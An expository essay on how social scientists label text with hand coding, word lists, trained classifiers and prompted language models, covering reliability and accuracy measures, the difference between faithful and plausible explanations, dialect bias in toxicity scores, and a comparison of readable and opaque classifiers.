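# Explaining the labels of opaque text classifiers in social-science research

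## How text is turned into labels, by hand and by machine

Text classification sorts texts into categories. Political scientists and communication researchers use it to turn speeches, news articles and online comments into data. Each text gets a label, such as uncivil, hateful or left-wing, and the researchers then compare the labels across parties, countries or years. For example, a researcher might sort the comments under news articles into civil and uncivil. People used to do all of this labelling by hand, but programs now do much of it because nobody can read millions of comments. Many of these programs are opaque classifiers, meaning that a reader can't tell from their parameters (the numbers that determine how they behave) why a particular text got its label. Many techniques are now meant to explain such labels, and what they have to explain depends on how the label was produced.

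### Coding by hand

Social scientists call the manual method content analysis. It starts from a construct, the theoretical quality that the researcher wants to measure, here incivility. Such constructs rarely have one agreed meaning, and in *How we do things with words*, Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues (2019) argue that social and cultural concepts have no absolute ground truth. They borrow a distinction from the political scientists Adcock and Collier between the background concept, which is the full range of things people mean by a word, and the systematized concept, which is the one formulation a study adopts. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025), a study of tweets by members of parliament in 26 democracies, defines incivility as hostile, disrespectful or contemptuous political language and leaves out misinformation and hate speech as such.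 Another team could define incivility differently and would then measure something else under the same name.

The researcher next writes a codebook, the rules for which texts get which label. It defines the unit to be labeled, which in most manual studies is a single message, according to the reference entry *Impoliteness (Hate Speech/Incivility)*. It also has to settle difficult cases. Törnberg and Chueri's codebook had examples for every score and explicit rules for irony, religious rhetoric and indirect attacks. People called coders train on the codebook and then label the texts independently of one another. Labeling by hand is slow. *Online and uncivil?* (Coe, Kenski and Rains, 2014) covered three weeks of one local newspaper's website, a little over 300 articles and 6,400 comments.

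If two trained coders keep giving the same comment different labels, the labels tell us more about the coders than about the comments. So researchers have several coders label the same texts and measure how far they agree. The raw percentage of agreement flatters them, since two people who guess will also agree now and then. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

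α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means that the coders agree on everything, and an alpha of 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would produce. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers, Meg and Owen, each label the same ten items 0 or 1, where 1 could stand for uncivil. They agree on six of the ten, only slightly more often than chance would produce. Together they assign fourteen 0s and six 1s, and if those twenty values were paired at random, the pairs would disagree (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19) = 44.2 percent of the time. Meg and Owen disagree 40 percent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.400 ÷ 0.442 = 0.095.

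The same formula covers any number of coders, missing labels and ordered scales, where confusing a 0 with a 3 counts as a larger error than confusing a 0 with a 1. Some studies instead report kappa, a related coefficient that also corrects for chance. Two of Törnberg and Chueri's coders reached a kappa of 0.77 on 197 tweets that both had coded.

Alpha measures reliability, not validity, which is the degree to which a measurement captures its construct. Two coders who both overlook sarcasm can reach an alpha of 1 and still miss much of the incivility. Even so, researchers judge programs against human labels, which are called reference labels when used this way. Wankmüller (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis*, concedes that people are not very reliable coders of text but still treats comparison with their codings as the best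 check available.

### Word lists

The simplest automatic method is a word list, which social scientists call a dictionary. The program counts how many words in a comment match the list, and the researcher decides how many matches make the comment uncivil. The program learns nothing, so all the knowledge has to be in the list, and a good list takes work to build. *Developing an Incivility Dictionary for German Online Discussions* (Stoll, Wilms and Ziegele, 2023) describes a semi-automated procedure that combines human and machine knowledge to build one such dictionary, called DIKI.

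If the list contains "idiot", the program correctly flags "You are an idiot". But it also flags "I felt like an idiot when the bill came" and doesn't flag "Did your mother help you write this?"

### Classifiers trained on word counts

The next step was supervised learning, in which a program works out from examples which words matter and how much. The researcher supplies a few thousand comments with their reference labels and converts the comments into a table, the document-feature matrix, with one row per comment and one column per word. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the comment. Each column is a feature, a measured property of the text, and the researcher can add other features, such as word pairs or a dictionary score.

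A learning algorithm then fits a function from the rows to the labels. In logistic regression, a simple algorithm, the function has one weight for each word plus a constant. To label a new comment, the program multiplies each word's count by its weight, adds the products and the constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). If training produces a constant of −1.5, a weight of +2.4 for "idiot", +0.3 for "you" and zero for the other words in the example, "You are an idiot" gets z = 1.2 and a probability of 0.77. The usual cut-off is 0.5, so the program labels the comment uncivil. But it also labels "I felt like an idiot when the bill came" uncivil, with z = 0.9 and a probability of 0.71.

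The weights are better informed than a hand-made list, but they are still applied to word counts, which discard word order. Counts also treat all words as equally different from one another. Wankmüller notes that the table places "excellent" no closer to "outstanding" than to "terrible". Stoll, Ziegele and Quiring (2020) ran into these limits in *Detecting Impoliteness and Incivility in Online Discussions*, using 10,000 hand-coded comments from the Facebook pages of German news outlets. They trained classifiers on single words, word sequences and dictionary features, and all had high error rates. The classifiers missed subtle incivility, and commenters often used words associated with incivility harmlessly. In the aggregate, however, machine and hand labels showed similar patterns in how incivility was distributed and how users reacted to it.

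### Fine-tuned transformers

A transformer is a type of neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple computations. One of the most popular is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its training has two stages. In pretraining, engineers give it large amounts of text with some words hidden and adjust its parameters until it predicts the hidden words well. They also train it to predict whether one sentence follows another. Neither task needs human labels. In fine-tuning, the researcher then supplies comments with reference labels, and training adjusts the same parameters further until the network's output matches the labels.

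*BERT and Explainable AI* (Küpfer and Meyer 2023), a tutorial for social scientists, compares a word-count classifier to a biology student who has to learn the language and the biology at the same time, and BERT to one who already speaks the language. Fine-tuning BERT therefore needs fewer labelled texts than training a large network from scratch, for which Wankmüller cites a 2016 rule of thumb of around 5,000 examples per category.

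BERT takes the comment as input in the form of an ordered sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A computation called attention then updates each token's numbers using those of the tokens on both sides of it, with larger weights for the tokens that matter more. BERT's standard version repeats this through twelve layers. By the end, "idiot" after "you are an" has different numbers from "idiot" after "I felt like an". A last step turns the result into a probability for each label, so the two comments that the word-count classifier could not tell apart can now get different probabilities.

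Wankmüller compared BERT and two related transformers with conventional classifiers on speeches from the UK parliament, tweets about legalising abortion and comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The transformers performed better on every task and with every size of training set. They are also far larger, with well over 100 million parameters each, compared with 3,001 for a logistic regression over 3,000 words.

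### Prompted models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are much larger networks that produce text in response to instructions. A researcher who uses one as a classifier writes instructions (the prompt), appends the comment, and gets the label from the model's answer. The model's parameters do not change in the process.

Törnberg and Chueri labelled about 13.8 million tweets this way with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Their prompt is in effect a short codebook, with a scale from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil), examples for each score and ten decision rules. For example, "The policy failed" is a 0 and "The minister is incompetent" is a 2. A tweet that quotes abuse to condemn it usually gets a 0, and the lower score applies in cases of real doubt. The model received tweets in batches of 50, in their original languages and without information about the author's party,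 and returned a list of tweet numbers and scores.

Stoll, Ziegele and Quiring needed their 10,000 coded comments to build the classifiers, whereas Törnberg and Chueri had four coders label 1,195 tweets only to check a classifier that already worked.

### Counting the right and wrong labels

Such a check works the same way for all four kinds of classifier. Coders and the program label the same texts, and the researcher compares the labels. A trained classifier must be tested on texts that were not used to train it, so the teaching slides *Computational Analysis of Digital Communication* split the hand-coded texts into one part for training and another for testing.

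In an invented example, coders label 30 of 100 comments uncivil. That share is realistic, since content analyses of American and German news sites have found that between 20 and 40 percent of comments are uncivil.

| | Coders: uncivil | Coders: civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: uncivil | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Classifier: civil | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here (20 + 65) ÷ 100 = 0.85. Precision is the share of comments flagged as uncivil that really are uncivil, here 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80. Recall is the share of uncivil comments that the classifier found, here 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.73. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a high F1 requires both high precision and high recall. With a precision of 1.0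 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18.

Accuracy alone can be very misleading when a label is rare. A program that labeled all 100 comments civil would have an accuracy of 0.70 but find none of the uncivil ones. In an example used by lecturers at Stanford, 0.3 percent of tweets are in Telugu, so a detector that labels every tweet "not Telugu" is 99.7 percent accurate and has a recall of zero.

The balance between precision and recall matters as much to a social scientist as the overall score, because an imbalance pushes the estimated rate up or down. *When Large Language Models Do Not Work* (2025) reports results for several prompted models on personal attacks in online comments. Amazon's Nova Lite had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.61, while the 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 had 0.78 and 0.97. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of flagged comments to real attacks,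 so Nova Lite flagged about two thirds as many comments as contained attacks, and Llama flagged about a quarter too many. Two research teams with the same comments and the same question could therefore publish quite different rates of hostility. In Törnberg and Chueri's study, GPT-4.1 also undercounted, with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.65 for severe incivility.

### Four terms for explanations

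These scores measure how often a label is right, but they don't show why a given comment got its label. Researchers use two pairs of terms to discuss that question.

*Methods Overview* (Molnar, 2025) separates local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global methods, which describe how features affect predictions on average. A local explanation might be that a comment was labeled uncivil because "idiot" added 2.4 to its total score. A global explanation might be that, across all comments, insults and the word "you" raise the probability of the uncivil label most.

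*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the classifier reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Most later work follows this distinction. For example, a classifier might rely on exclamation marks because the uncivil comments in its training data were full of them. If it labels "You idiot!!!" as uncivil, an explanation that highlights "idiot" is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that highlights the exclamation marks is faithful, though most readers would find it odd.

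Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that people cannot judge it by looking at the explanation, since anyone who already knew how the classifier worked would not need one. A panel of coders' approval of an explanation therefore measures its plausibility. Sun (2026) still uses both terms in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps its users achieve their goals.

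## Why these classifiers are hard to explain, and what researchers need explained

Researchers call classifiers black boxes for several unrelated reasons. Some can be inspected in full but have too many parameters to keep in mind, such as a logistic regression with 30,000 weights. Some are commercial services that may be fairly simple inside, but whose owners keep the details private. Others reproduce labels that were vague to begin with, and studying their parameters will not make those labels clearer. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a study of whether researchers report where their training labels come from, points out that writing on black boxes often conflates complexity with concealment. A company can end the concealment by publishing its model, but a reader who had all 100 million parameters of a transformer would still not know why it labelled a comment uncivil.

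### Too many weights, and weights that mislead

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict test of readability called simulatability: a person should be able to take a text and the model's parameters and work through every step to the label in a reasonable time. A person can do this with a logistic regression for one short comment, since "You are an idiot" involves only four weights and a constant, but not for the classifier as a whole. Each word pair that a researcher includes adds a feature, so a vocabulary of 3,000 words soon grows into tens of thousands of features. Lipton therefore argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable.

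A weaker test, decomposability, only requires that each input and each weight make sense by itself. Correlated words make even this test hard to pass. Suppose that every training comment containing "fake" or "news" contains each word exactly once. Weights of 1 and 1 then give every training comment the same total as weights of 2 and 0, or 5 and −3, but the three classifiers give different scores to a new comment that contains only "news". Someone who read the last pair of weights would conclude that "news" makes a comment more civil. Many training methods penalise large weights, which would rule out 5 and −3. But Radford and Joseph (2020), in *Theory In, Theory Out*, a guide to using social theory in machine learning, note that such methods often choose arbitrarily among correlated features.

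### Effects that depend on the other words

In the logistic regression, "idiot" adds the same 2.4 to the score of every comment that contains it, but in a transformer its effect depends on the words around it. The word might decide the label in "You are an idiot" and hardly matter in "Only an idiot would call you stupid". In a 20-word comment, the other 19 words have 2^19, or 524,288, possible subsets, and "idiot" may have a different effect alongside each one.

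What a network has learned is also spread across its parameters, and no single parameter stands for insults. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, mention a neuron, a small computing unit in a network, that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Other neurons respond to a single concept, but mixed ones like this make it hard to understand a network by studying one neuron at a time.

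Saynova (2023), in *Text Representations and Explainability for Political Science Applications*, observes that the complexity of current methods limits how far a political scientist can interact with the model. A researcher who disagrees with a label from a dictionary can find the word that caused it and delete that entry, but a fine-tuned transformer has no word list to edit.

Lipton distinguishes two further things that people mean by interpretability. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. Post-hoc interpretability concerns information extracted from a trained model, such as highlighted words, a sentence of justification or a similar example. This information often doesn't reveal how the model works. Deep networks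 can be more interpretable than linear models in this second sense, because they take in ordinary text, while linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well. So a claim that one classifier is more interpretable than another is unclear unless it specifies which definition it uses.

### A service that changes and then closes

Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, Jigsaw's umbrella term for harmful comments. It is free and covers 18 languages. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 50 that used it to measure online discourse.

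Jigsaw published more about Perspective than most companies do about their commercial tools, including model cards, research papers and evaluations of its biases. But it did not document who had labelled the training comments, or that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text. It also retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a widely used set of test prompts in 2023 with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49 percent in the number labelled toxic. A researcher who scored comments as they came in and compared toxicity across two years could have mistaken such an update for a change in public discourse.

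Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, rules out direct help with migration, and cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool as reasons. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Later scholars will be able to look up old scores in the archive, but they won't be able to run the simplest experiment on a closed classifier, which is to change one word in a text and see how the score moves.

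Replacements can have the same problem. OpenAI, for example, may change the model behind its moderation service while keeping the same model name. Hartmann and colleagues recommend classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers instead. Downloading a model fixes its version but doesn't make its parameters easier to interpret.

### Labels that were vague from the start

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of the discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its instructions to coders required only one of the two. A rude joke that would drive no one away is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. Even a perfect explanation of how Perspective scored the joke would not settle which meaning the score was supposed to capture.

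Radford and Joseph argue that collecting more labels does not solve such problems, because the disagreement is about what the construct is. In a project on social identities in tweets, which Joseph worked on, non-expert coders gave unreliable labels even after discussing the task. Label quality rose markedly once the team adopted a definition from sociology's affect control theory. The team also brought in coders who specialised in that theory, so the definition may not account for all of the improvement.

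### Toxicity scores and African American English

The best-known case of a biased toxicity classifier combines several of these problems. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card et al., 2019) studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers had labelled for offensive, abusive or hateful language. A separate program estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35).

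Sap and colleagues then trained a neural classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection labelled 46.3 percent of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, against 9.0 percent of the non-offensive tweets in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on the AAE tweets, at 94.3 percent against 87.5. The AAE error rate and accuracy can both be true only if the coders had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive. The classifier mislabelled 5.7 percent of all AAE tweets and 46.3 percent of the non-offensive ones, so at most about 12 percent (5.7 ÷ 46.3) of the AAE tweets were non-offensive. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better on AAE tweets, and missed how often it mislabelled the non-offensive ones.

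The pattern also appeared in new tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive or abusive. In another collection, from users who had reported their race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive". Sap and colleagues acknowledge that both comparisons assume the groups do not differ in how offensive their tweets are. Similarly, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent, though speakers of AAE understand the first as harmless.

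Later studies suggest that the problem persisted in classifiers after 2019. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) examined Perspective, the open-source Detoxify models and three sentiment tools on tweets, YouTube data and interviews. It used statistical controls for grammar, vocabulary and meaning to isolate the effect of AAE expressions, which addresses the assumption that Sap and colleagues had to make. In one example, Perspective gave a text ending "The police murder us" a higher toxicity score than "African-Americans deserve to die respectfully". Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, an open model, and found that it scored AAE text 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". Openness alone did not prevent the bias.

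Openness helps researchers find the source of a bias. Sap and colleagues had the labels used to train their classifiers and could trace much of the problem to them. Hartmann and colleagues write that outsiders can measure the disparity in Perspective but can't establish whether it comes from the people who labelled the comments, the instructions they were given or the choice of comments.

### Questions about the classifier and questions about society

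Researchers want different things from an explanation, and some of their questions are not about the classifier at all.

| Question | What it is about | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this label right? | One text and the codebook | A coder who rereads the text |
| Does the classifier measure the construct? | The classifier | Tests against reference labels, group by group, and faithful global explanations |
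| Can another scholar check the work? | The research procedure | A fixed version, the training labels and the coders' instructions |
| What distinguishes the groups? | Society, seen through the classifier | Differences that persist after checks for errors and artefacts |
| Why do people talk this way? | Society | Social theory and evidence from outside the texts |

An explanation of a single label does little to answer the first question. If the classifier labels "I felt like an idiot when the bill came" uncivil, a high score for "idiot" shows where the mistake came from, but a reader has to notice the mistake first. Answering the second question requires evidence about many texts. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Gervais and colleagues (2025) that compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with hand-coded incivility. F1 never exceeded 0.33, whatever cut-off the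 researchers chose. Yet papers have used the toxicity score to study political incivility without mentioning that the two constructs differ.

Radford and Joseph warn against another confusion, in which researchers treat interpretation, explanation and theory-building as one task. Interpretation asks what the model learned and how well it learned it. Explanation asks what in the social world led the model to learn it. Theory-building asks what the results teach us about the world. (Most other authors use "explanation" more broadly, for any account of why a classifier produced a label.)

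In the dialect case, interpretation would show that certain AAE expressions raise the score. Explanation would trace this to coders who judged tweets without considering dialect, and perhaps to how compilers built the smaller collection, by searching Twitter for terms from a hate-speech database. A researcher who skipped the explanation and went straight to theory might conclude that African Americans are ruder online. Radford and Joseph call theories drawn from a model's output in this way folk theories, because people fill the gaps with common sense and the results reinforce existing myths.

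Researchers can make the same mistake when they interpret differences between groups. If a classifier separates left-wing from right-wing speeches mainly by phrases such as "my department", it may have learned who was in government when the speeches were given and nothing about ideology. The researcher can discover this only by knowing which party was in office, and the classifier's parameters don't contain that information.

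Studying the classifier helps even less with questions about why people talk as they do. Smart and Kasirzadeh call the answers socio-structural explanations, which refer to institutions, norms and the distribution of resources. They discuss an algorithm that predicts patients' health risks from past healthcare costs and underestimates the risk for a racial group that could not afford care. Someone who looked only at the model would see that low costs lead to a low predicted risk, but would need to know about access to care to understand why this is wrong. Similarly, researchers might correctly find with a classifier that one party's supporters write more uncivil comments, but they could not tell from its parameters whether anger, moderation rules or the design of the website is responsible.

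### Science wants understanding, engineering wants a working program

Most explanation methods come from computer science, and Laugwitz (2023) argues in *The right kind of explanation* that computer scientists and communication researchers have different standards for good work. Communication researchers mostly follow critical rationalism, Karl Popper's view of science. They test a hypothesis first against logic and existing theory, then against data, and want reliable, valid knowledge that other people can follow. Machine learning mostly works in what Laugwitz, following the computer scientist Amnon Eden, calls a technocratic paradigm. Its practitioners doubt that anyone can predict how a program will behave, so they run it to find out, and they are content with a satisfactory application that others can reuse.

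The difference affects which errors matter. Laugwitz gives the example of a classifier that treats any sentence containing the word "Islam" as toxic. A company looking for potentially troublesome discussions might accept this error, since a moderator can dismiss the false alarms. The same error would ruin a study of hostility towards Muslims, because every neutral mention of the religion would count as evidence of hatred.

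Developers often test an explanation by how users react to it or how well they perform with it, which favors plausible explanations. Laugwitz wants explanations for checking validity, so for her an explanation must first be faithful, and whether it satisfies the user does not matter. Lipton makes the related point that people want interpretability when they care about something that test scores, which measure agreement with labels, leave out.

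The two camps overlap somewhat. Laugwitz credits computer scientists with questioning whether models learn relevant features or accidental patterns in the data. She also notes that some researchers consider validity established once automated and manual labels are similar enough, which is close to the engineering standard.

### Can an unexplained label support a scientific claim?

Laugwitz believes that a researcher who can't explain a model can't rule out that it relies on spurious correlations. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

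1. "Comments on site A are more uncivil than comments on site B" is a scientific claim, so the researcher must be able to justify it to others.
2. If the claim rests on a classifier's labels, the justification must include grounds for believing that the labels capture incivility.
3. Nobody has such grounds without knowing that the classifier relies on features that belong to incivility.
4. Without an explanation, nobody can know what an opaque classifier relies on.

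It follows that unexplained labels cannot support the claim.

The first premise holds for published findings but not for every use of a classifier. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that opacity is a problem mainly when scientists treat a network's outputs as claims that need justification. In what philosophers call the context of discovery, the output only suggests where to look. For example, a researcher could use an opaque classifier to find unusual comments, then read them, form a hypothesis and test it with hand-coded data. The published claim would then rest on the hand coding.

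The second premise is sound, but how accurate the labels must be depends on the claim. A classifier that misses a third of the uncivil comments on both sites, and makes few other mistakes, will still rank the sites correctly. Errors that are more common for one group are much more harmful. Suppose that 10 percent of the tweets by each of two groups are offensive, and that a classifier finds all of them but also mislabels the other tweets at the rates in the study by Sap and colleagues. It will label 52 percent of one group's tweets offensive (10 + 0.463 × 90) and 18 percent of the other's (10 + 0.090 × 90), an almost threefold difference even though the true rates are equal.

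Researchers disagree most about the third premise. Those who think validation is enough reject it, because they think agreement with careful hand labels on a random sample justifies the classifier's labels, whatever it relies on. The dialect case supports both sides. The coders had already labelled the AAE tweets too harshly, so agreement with their labels could not reveal the bias, and a list of the words that raised the score might have alerted a reader who knew the dialect. But Sap and colleagues found the bias by comparing the classifier's errors across groups and examining its training labels, not by reading the classifier. They knew which groups to compare because they already suspected a problem with dialect. An explanation is most valuable when nobody suspects a problem, since it can reveal that the classifier relies on something no one thought to test.

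The fourth premise is too strong. Outsiders compared Perspective's scores for "I saw his ass yesterday" and "I saw him yesterday" and learned, without seeing its parameters, that it relied on the expression "his ass". But such experiments reveal only the dependencies that someone thinks to test. Laugwitz also doubts most existing techniques. In her view, methods that approximate a model from outside add more uncertainty, and methods based on its internals rarely explain the whole model. Like Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for using readable models from the start, she sees more promise in classifiers that people can read directly.

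The strict form of the conclusion therefore doesn't follow. A researcher can support a claim with unexplained labels if there is good evidence about how often they are wrong, and for whom. Users of Perspective found that, without such evidence, a high F1 on someone else's data and a good reputation are not enough.

### Human coders cannot fully explain their labels either

A common reply to the argument is that if unexplained labels were worthless, a century of hand-coded content analysis would be worthless too. Lipton remarks that people have none of the forms of transparency that critics demand of models. Nobody can trace a coder's judgement through the brain, and the processes by which people decide may be separate from those by which they explain their decisions.

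Sap and colleagues found evidence that coders' judgements depend on things the coders may not mention. They asked crowdworkers whether 1,351 tweets could be offensive to anyone, and collected five answers per tweet in each of three conditions. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its estimated dialect, and some were told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers answered yes 42.5 percent of the time when they saw only the tweet, 33.1 percent when they also saw the dialect, and 30.1 percent when they were told to consider race. The lower figures are not necessarily the correct ones, because three quarters of the workers were white and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the same tweets got different labels depending on information that the usual instructions had left out.

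So it would be unfair to demand a full causal account from classifiers alone. But coders usually give reasons that a colleague can dispute. Becker and Troschke (2023), in *Decoding Implicit Hate Speech*, show how they code antisemitic comments about the financier George Soros by drawing on the language, the context and knowledge of the world. They code "Evil $oros hands" as the stereotype of greed because the dollar sign links his name to money. They leave "He needs to go" out of the death-wish category because it could also mean that Soros should retire from public life. A critic can reject either decision without knowing how the coders arrived at it, because the reasons justify the label even if they don't describe that process.

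Laugwitz adds that coders help shape the shared understanding of the construct by discussing difficult cases and prompting the researcher to improve the rules, whereas a trained classifier "merely aims to mimic" the resulting labels. Coders also make mistakes that other people can anticipate. Lipton suggests that we might reasonably trust a model that errs only where people err, since we would lose nothing by handing it the task. A classifier that labels a plain greeting toxic fails that test, and it will repeat the error throughout the texts it processes. Coders can share a blind spot too, as they did with AAE, but a researcher can ask them about it.

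This contrast applies more to classifiers trained on examples than to prompted models. Törnberg and Chueri gave GPT-4.1 scoring rules and examples much like those their coders used, and a prompted model can also write reasons in the manner of Becker and Troschke. These reasons may not reflect how the model chose the label, but a colleague can check them against the tweet and the codebook, as with a coder's reasons.

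## Classifiers built to be readable

Laugwitz prefers classifiers that people can read directly, as does Rudin in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which is mostly about courts and hospitals. Rudin objects to the common practice of training an opaque model, fitting a simpler model to its predictions and calling the simpler model an explanation. If the simple model matched the opaque one everywhere, nobody would need the opaque one. So the two must disagree on some cases, and a user who knows only that they agree 90 percent of the time can't tell which explanations to distrust.

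Agreement also doesn't show that the two models use the same information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to its scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern.

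Her alternative is a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. For data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS found three rules. They predict an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

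Rudin rejects as a myth the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. When data are limited, many different models fit them about equally well, and the larger this set of models (which Rudin calls the Rashomon set), the more likely it is to include a readable one. Readable models also help analysts find mistakes in their data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

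However, Rudin makes this claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and number of arrests. A comment is a string of words, and word counts are a poor substitute for meaningful features, since Wankmüller's transformers beat word-count classifiers on every task. The claim therefore extends to text only if researchers can turn comments into a modest number of meaningful features without losing what the label depends on. Rudin concedes that this takes effort and knowledge of the subject. Social scientists have that knowledge and have already put some of it into dictionaries.

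### A theory written as a formula

Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with “Glass-box” Machine Learning*, tried this for integrative complexity, which is how far a text distinguishes several viewpoints and connects them. Coders score it from 1 to 7. A comment with a single simple view gets a 1, one that considers two or more viewpoints without connecting them gets a 3, and one that connects them gets a 5 or 7, depending on how developed the connection is.

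The team drew 4,800 comments at random from 1.2 million about the public role of religion. They took 300 for each combination of four countries (Australia, the United States, Germany and Switzerland) and four settings (news websites, Facebook pages of mainstream media, Facebook pages of partisan groups and alternative media, and Twitter). Half of the comments were in English and half in German. Two people coded each comment and settled their disagreements together. The coder pairs had reached alphas of 0.88 and 0.86 in a pretest.

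A formula for scoring complexity automatically already existed. It relies on LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary program that calculates the percentage of a text's words in each of many categories. In 2015, Wyss and colleagues used ten of these categories, each weighted +1 or −1, to study Swiss parliamentary debates.

| LIWC category | Examples | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|
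| Long words | six or more letters | +1 |
| Discrepancy | should, would, could | +1 |
| Tentativeness | maybe, perhaps, guess | +1 |
| Inclusiveness | and, with, include | +1 |
| Causation | because, effect, hence | +1 |
| Insight | think, know, consider | +1 |
| Inhibition | block, constrain, stop | +1 |
| Certainty | always, never | −1 |
| Negation | no, not, never | −1 |
| Exclusiveness | but, without, exclude | −1 |

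The score is the sum of the ten percentages, each multiplied by its weight. The signs of the weights are based on the theory that, for example, tentative writers are open to other views, while "always" and "never" suggest that the writer accepts only one.

An invented comment illustrates the formula: "Perhaps the law benefits children, but it badly hurts families who think religious schools could teach their own moral rules." It has 20 words, so each counts for 5 percent. Based on the examples in the table, the six long words add 30 points, "perhaps", "could" and "think" add 5 each, and "but" subtracts 5, for a total of 40. Most of the score therefore comes from long words. If the writer deletes "but" and starts a new sentence instead, the score rises to 47, although the contrast between the two viewpoints is less explicit.

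On the hand-coded comments, the formula's scores correlated with the coders' scores at −.07 in English and .01 in German. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement on which comments are more complex, and 0 means no relation. A researcher who applied the formula to online comments without checking it would have measured something almost unrelated to integrative complexity. Dobbrick and colleagues suggest that the formula failed because Wyss and colleagues had validated it on parliamentary speeches.

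### Learning how to combine the categories

The formula ignores context, so Dobbrick and colleagues first tried to correct for this by removing words that follow a negation, keeping only certain parts of speech, or reducing words to their base forms. No correlation rose above .16. They then adapted the vocabulary to online comments by adding words typical of complex and of simple comments, which gave correlations of .06 in English and .11 in German.

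The formula also fixes its weights in advance. To correct this, the team finally kept LIWC's percentages as the input but used learning algorithms to determine how to combine them, based on the hand-coded comments. The team trained each algorithm on nine tenths of the comments, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had served as the test.

Linear regression multiplies each percentage by a weight and adds the results, as the formula does, but its weights are the ones that best fit the coders' scores. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as whether more than 2 percent of the words are exclusive. It predicts a comment's score by averaging the scores of the training comments with the same answers. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random part of the comments and categories. The M5P algorithm grows a single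 tree and fits a separate linear regression at the end of each branch.

| Classifier | Input | Correlation with coders, English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | ten categories | −.07 | .01 |
| Linear regression | ten categories | .30 | .22 |
| M5P | ten categories | .64 | .62 |
| Random forest | ten categories | .68 | .67 |
| Linear regression | all LIWC categories | .52 | .60 |
| M5P | all LIWC categories | .62 | .65 |
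| Random forest | all LIWC categories | .70 | .71 |
| Random forest | full text | .73 | .72 |
| Neural network | full text | .71 | .69 |

The random forest on LIWC categories came within .03 of the best full-text classifier in both languages. Its root mean squared error on the seven-point scale was lower than that of the full-text forest, at 0.70 versus 0.76 points in English and 0.75 versus 0.85 in German. For integrative complexity, Rudin's claim about accuracy therefore holds for text as well.

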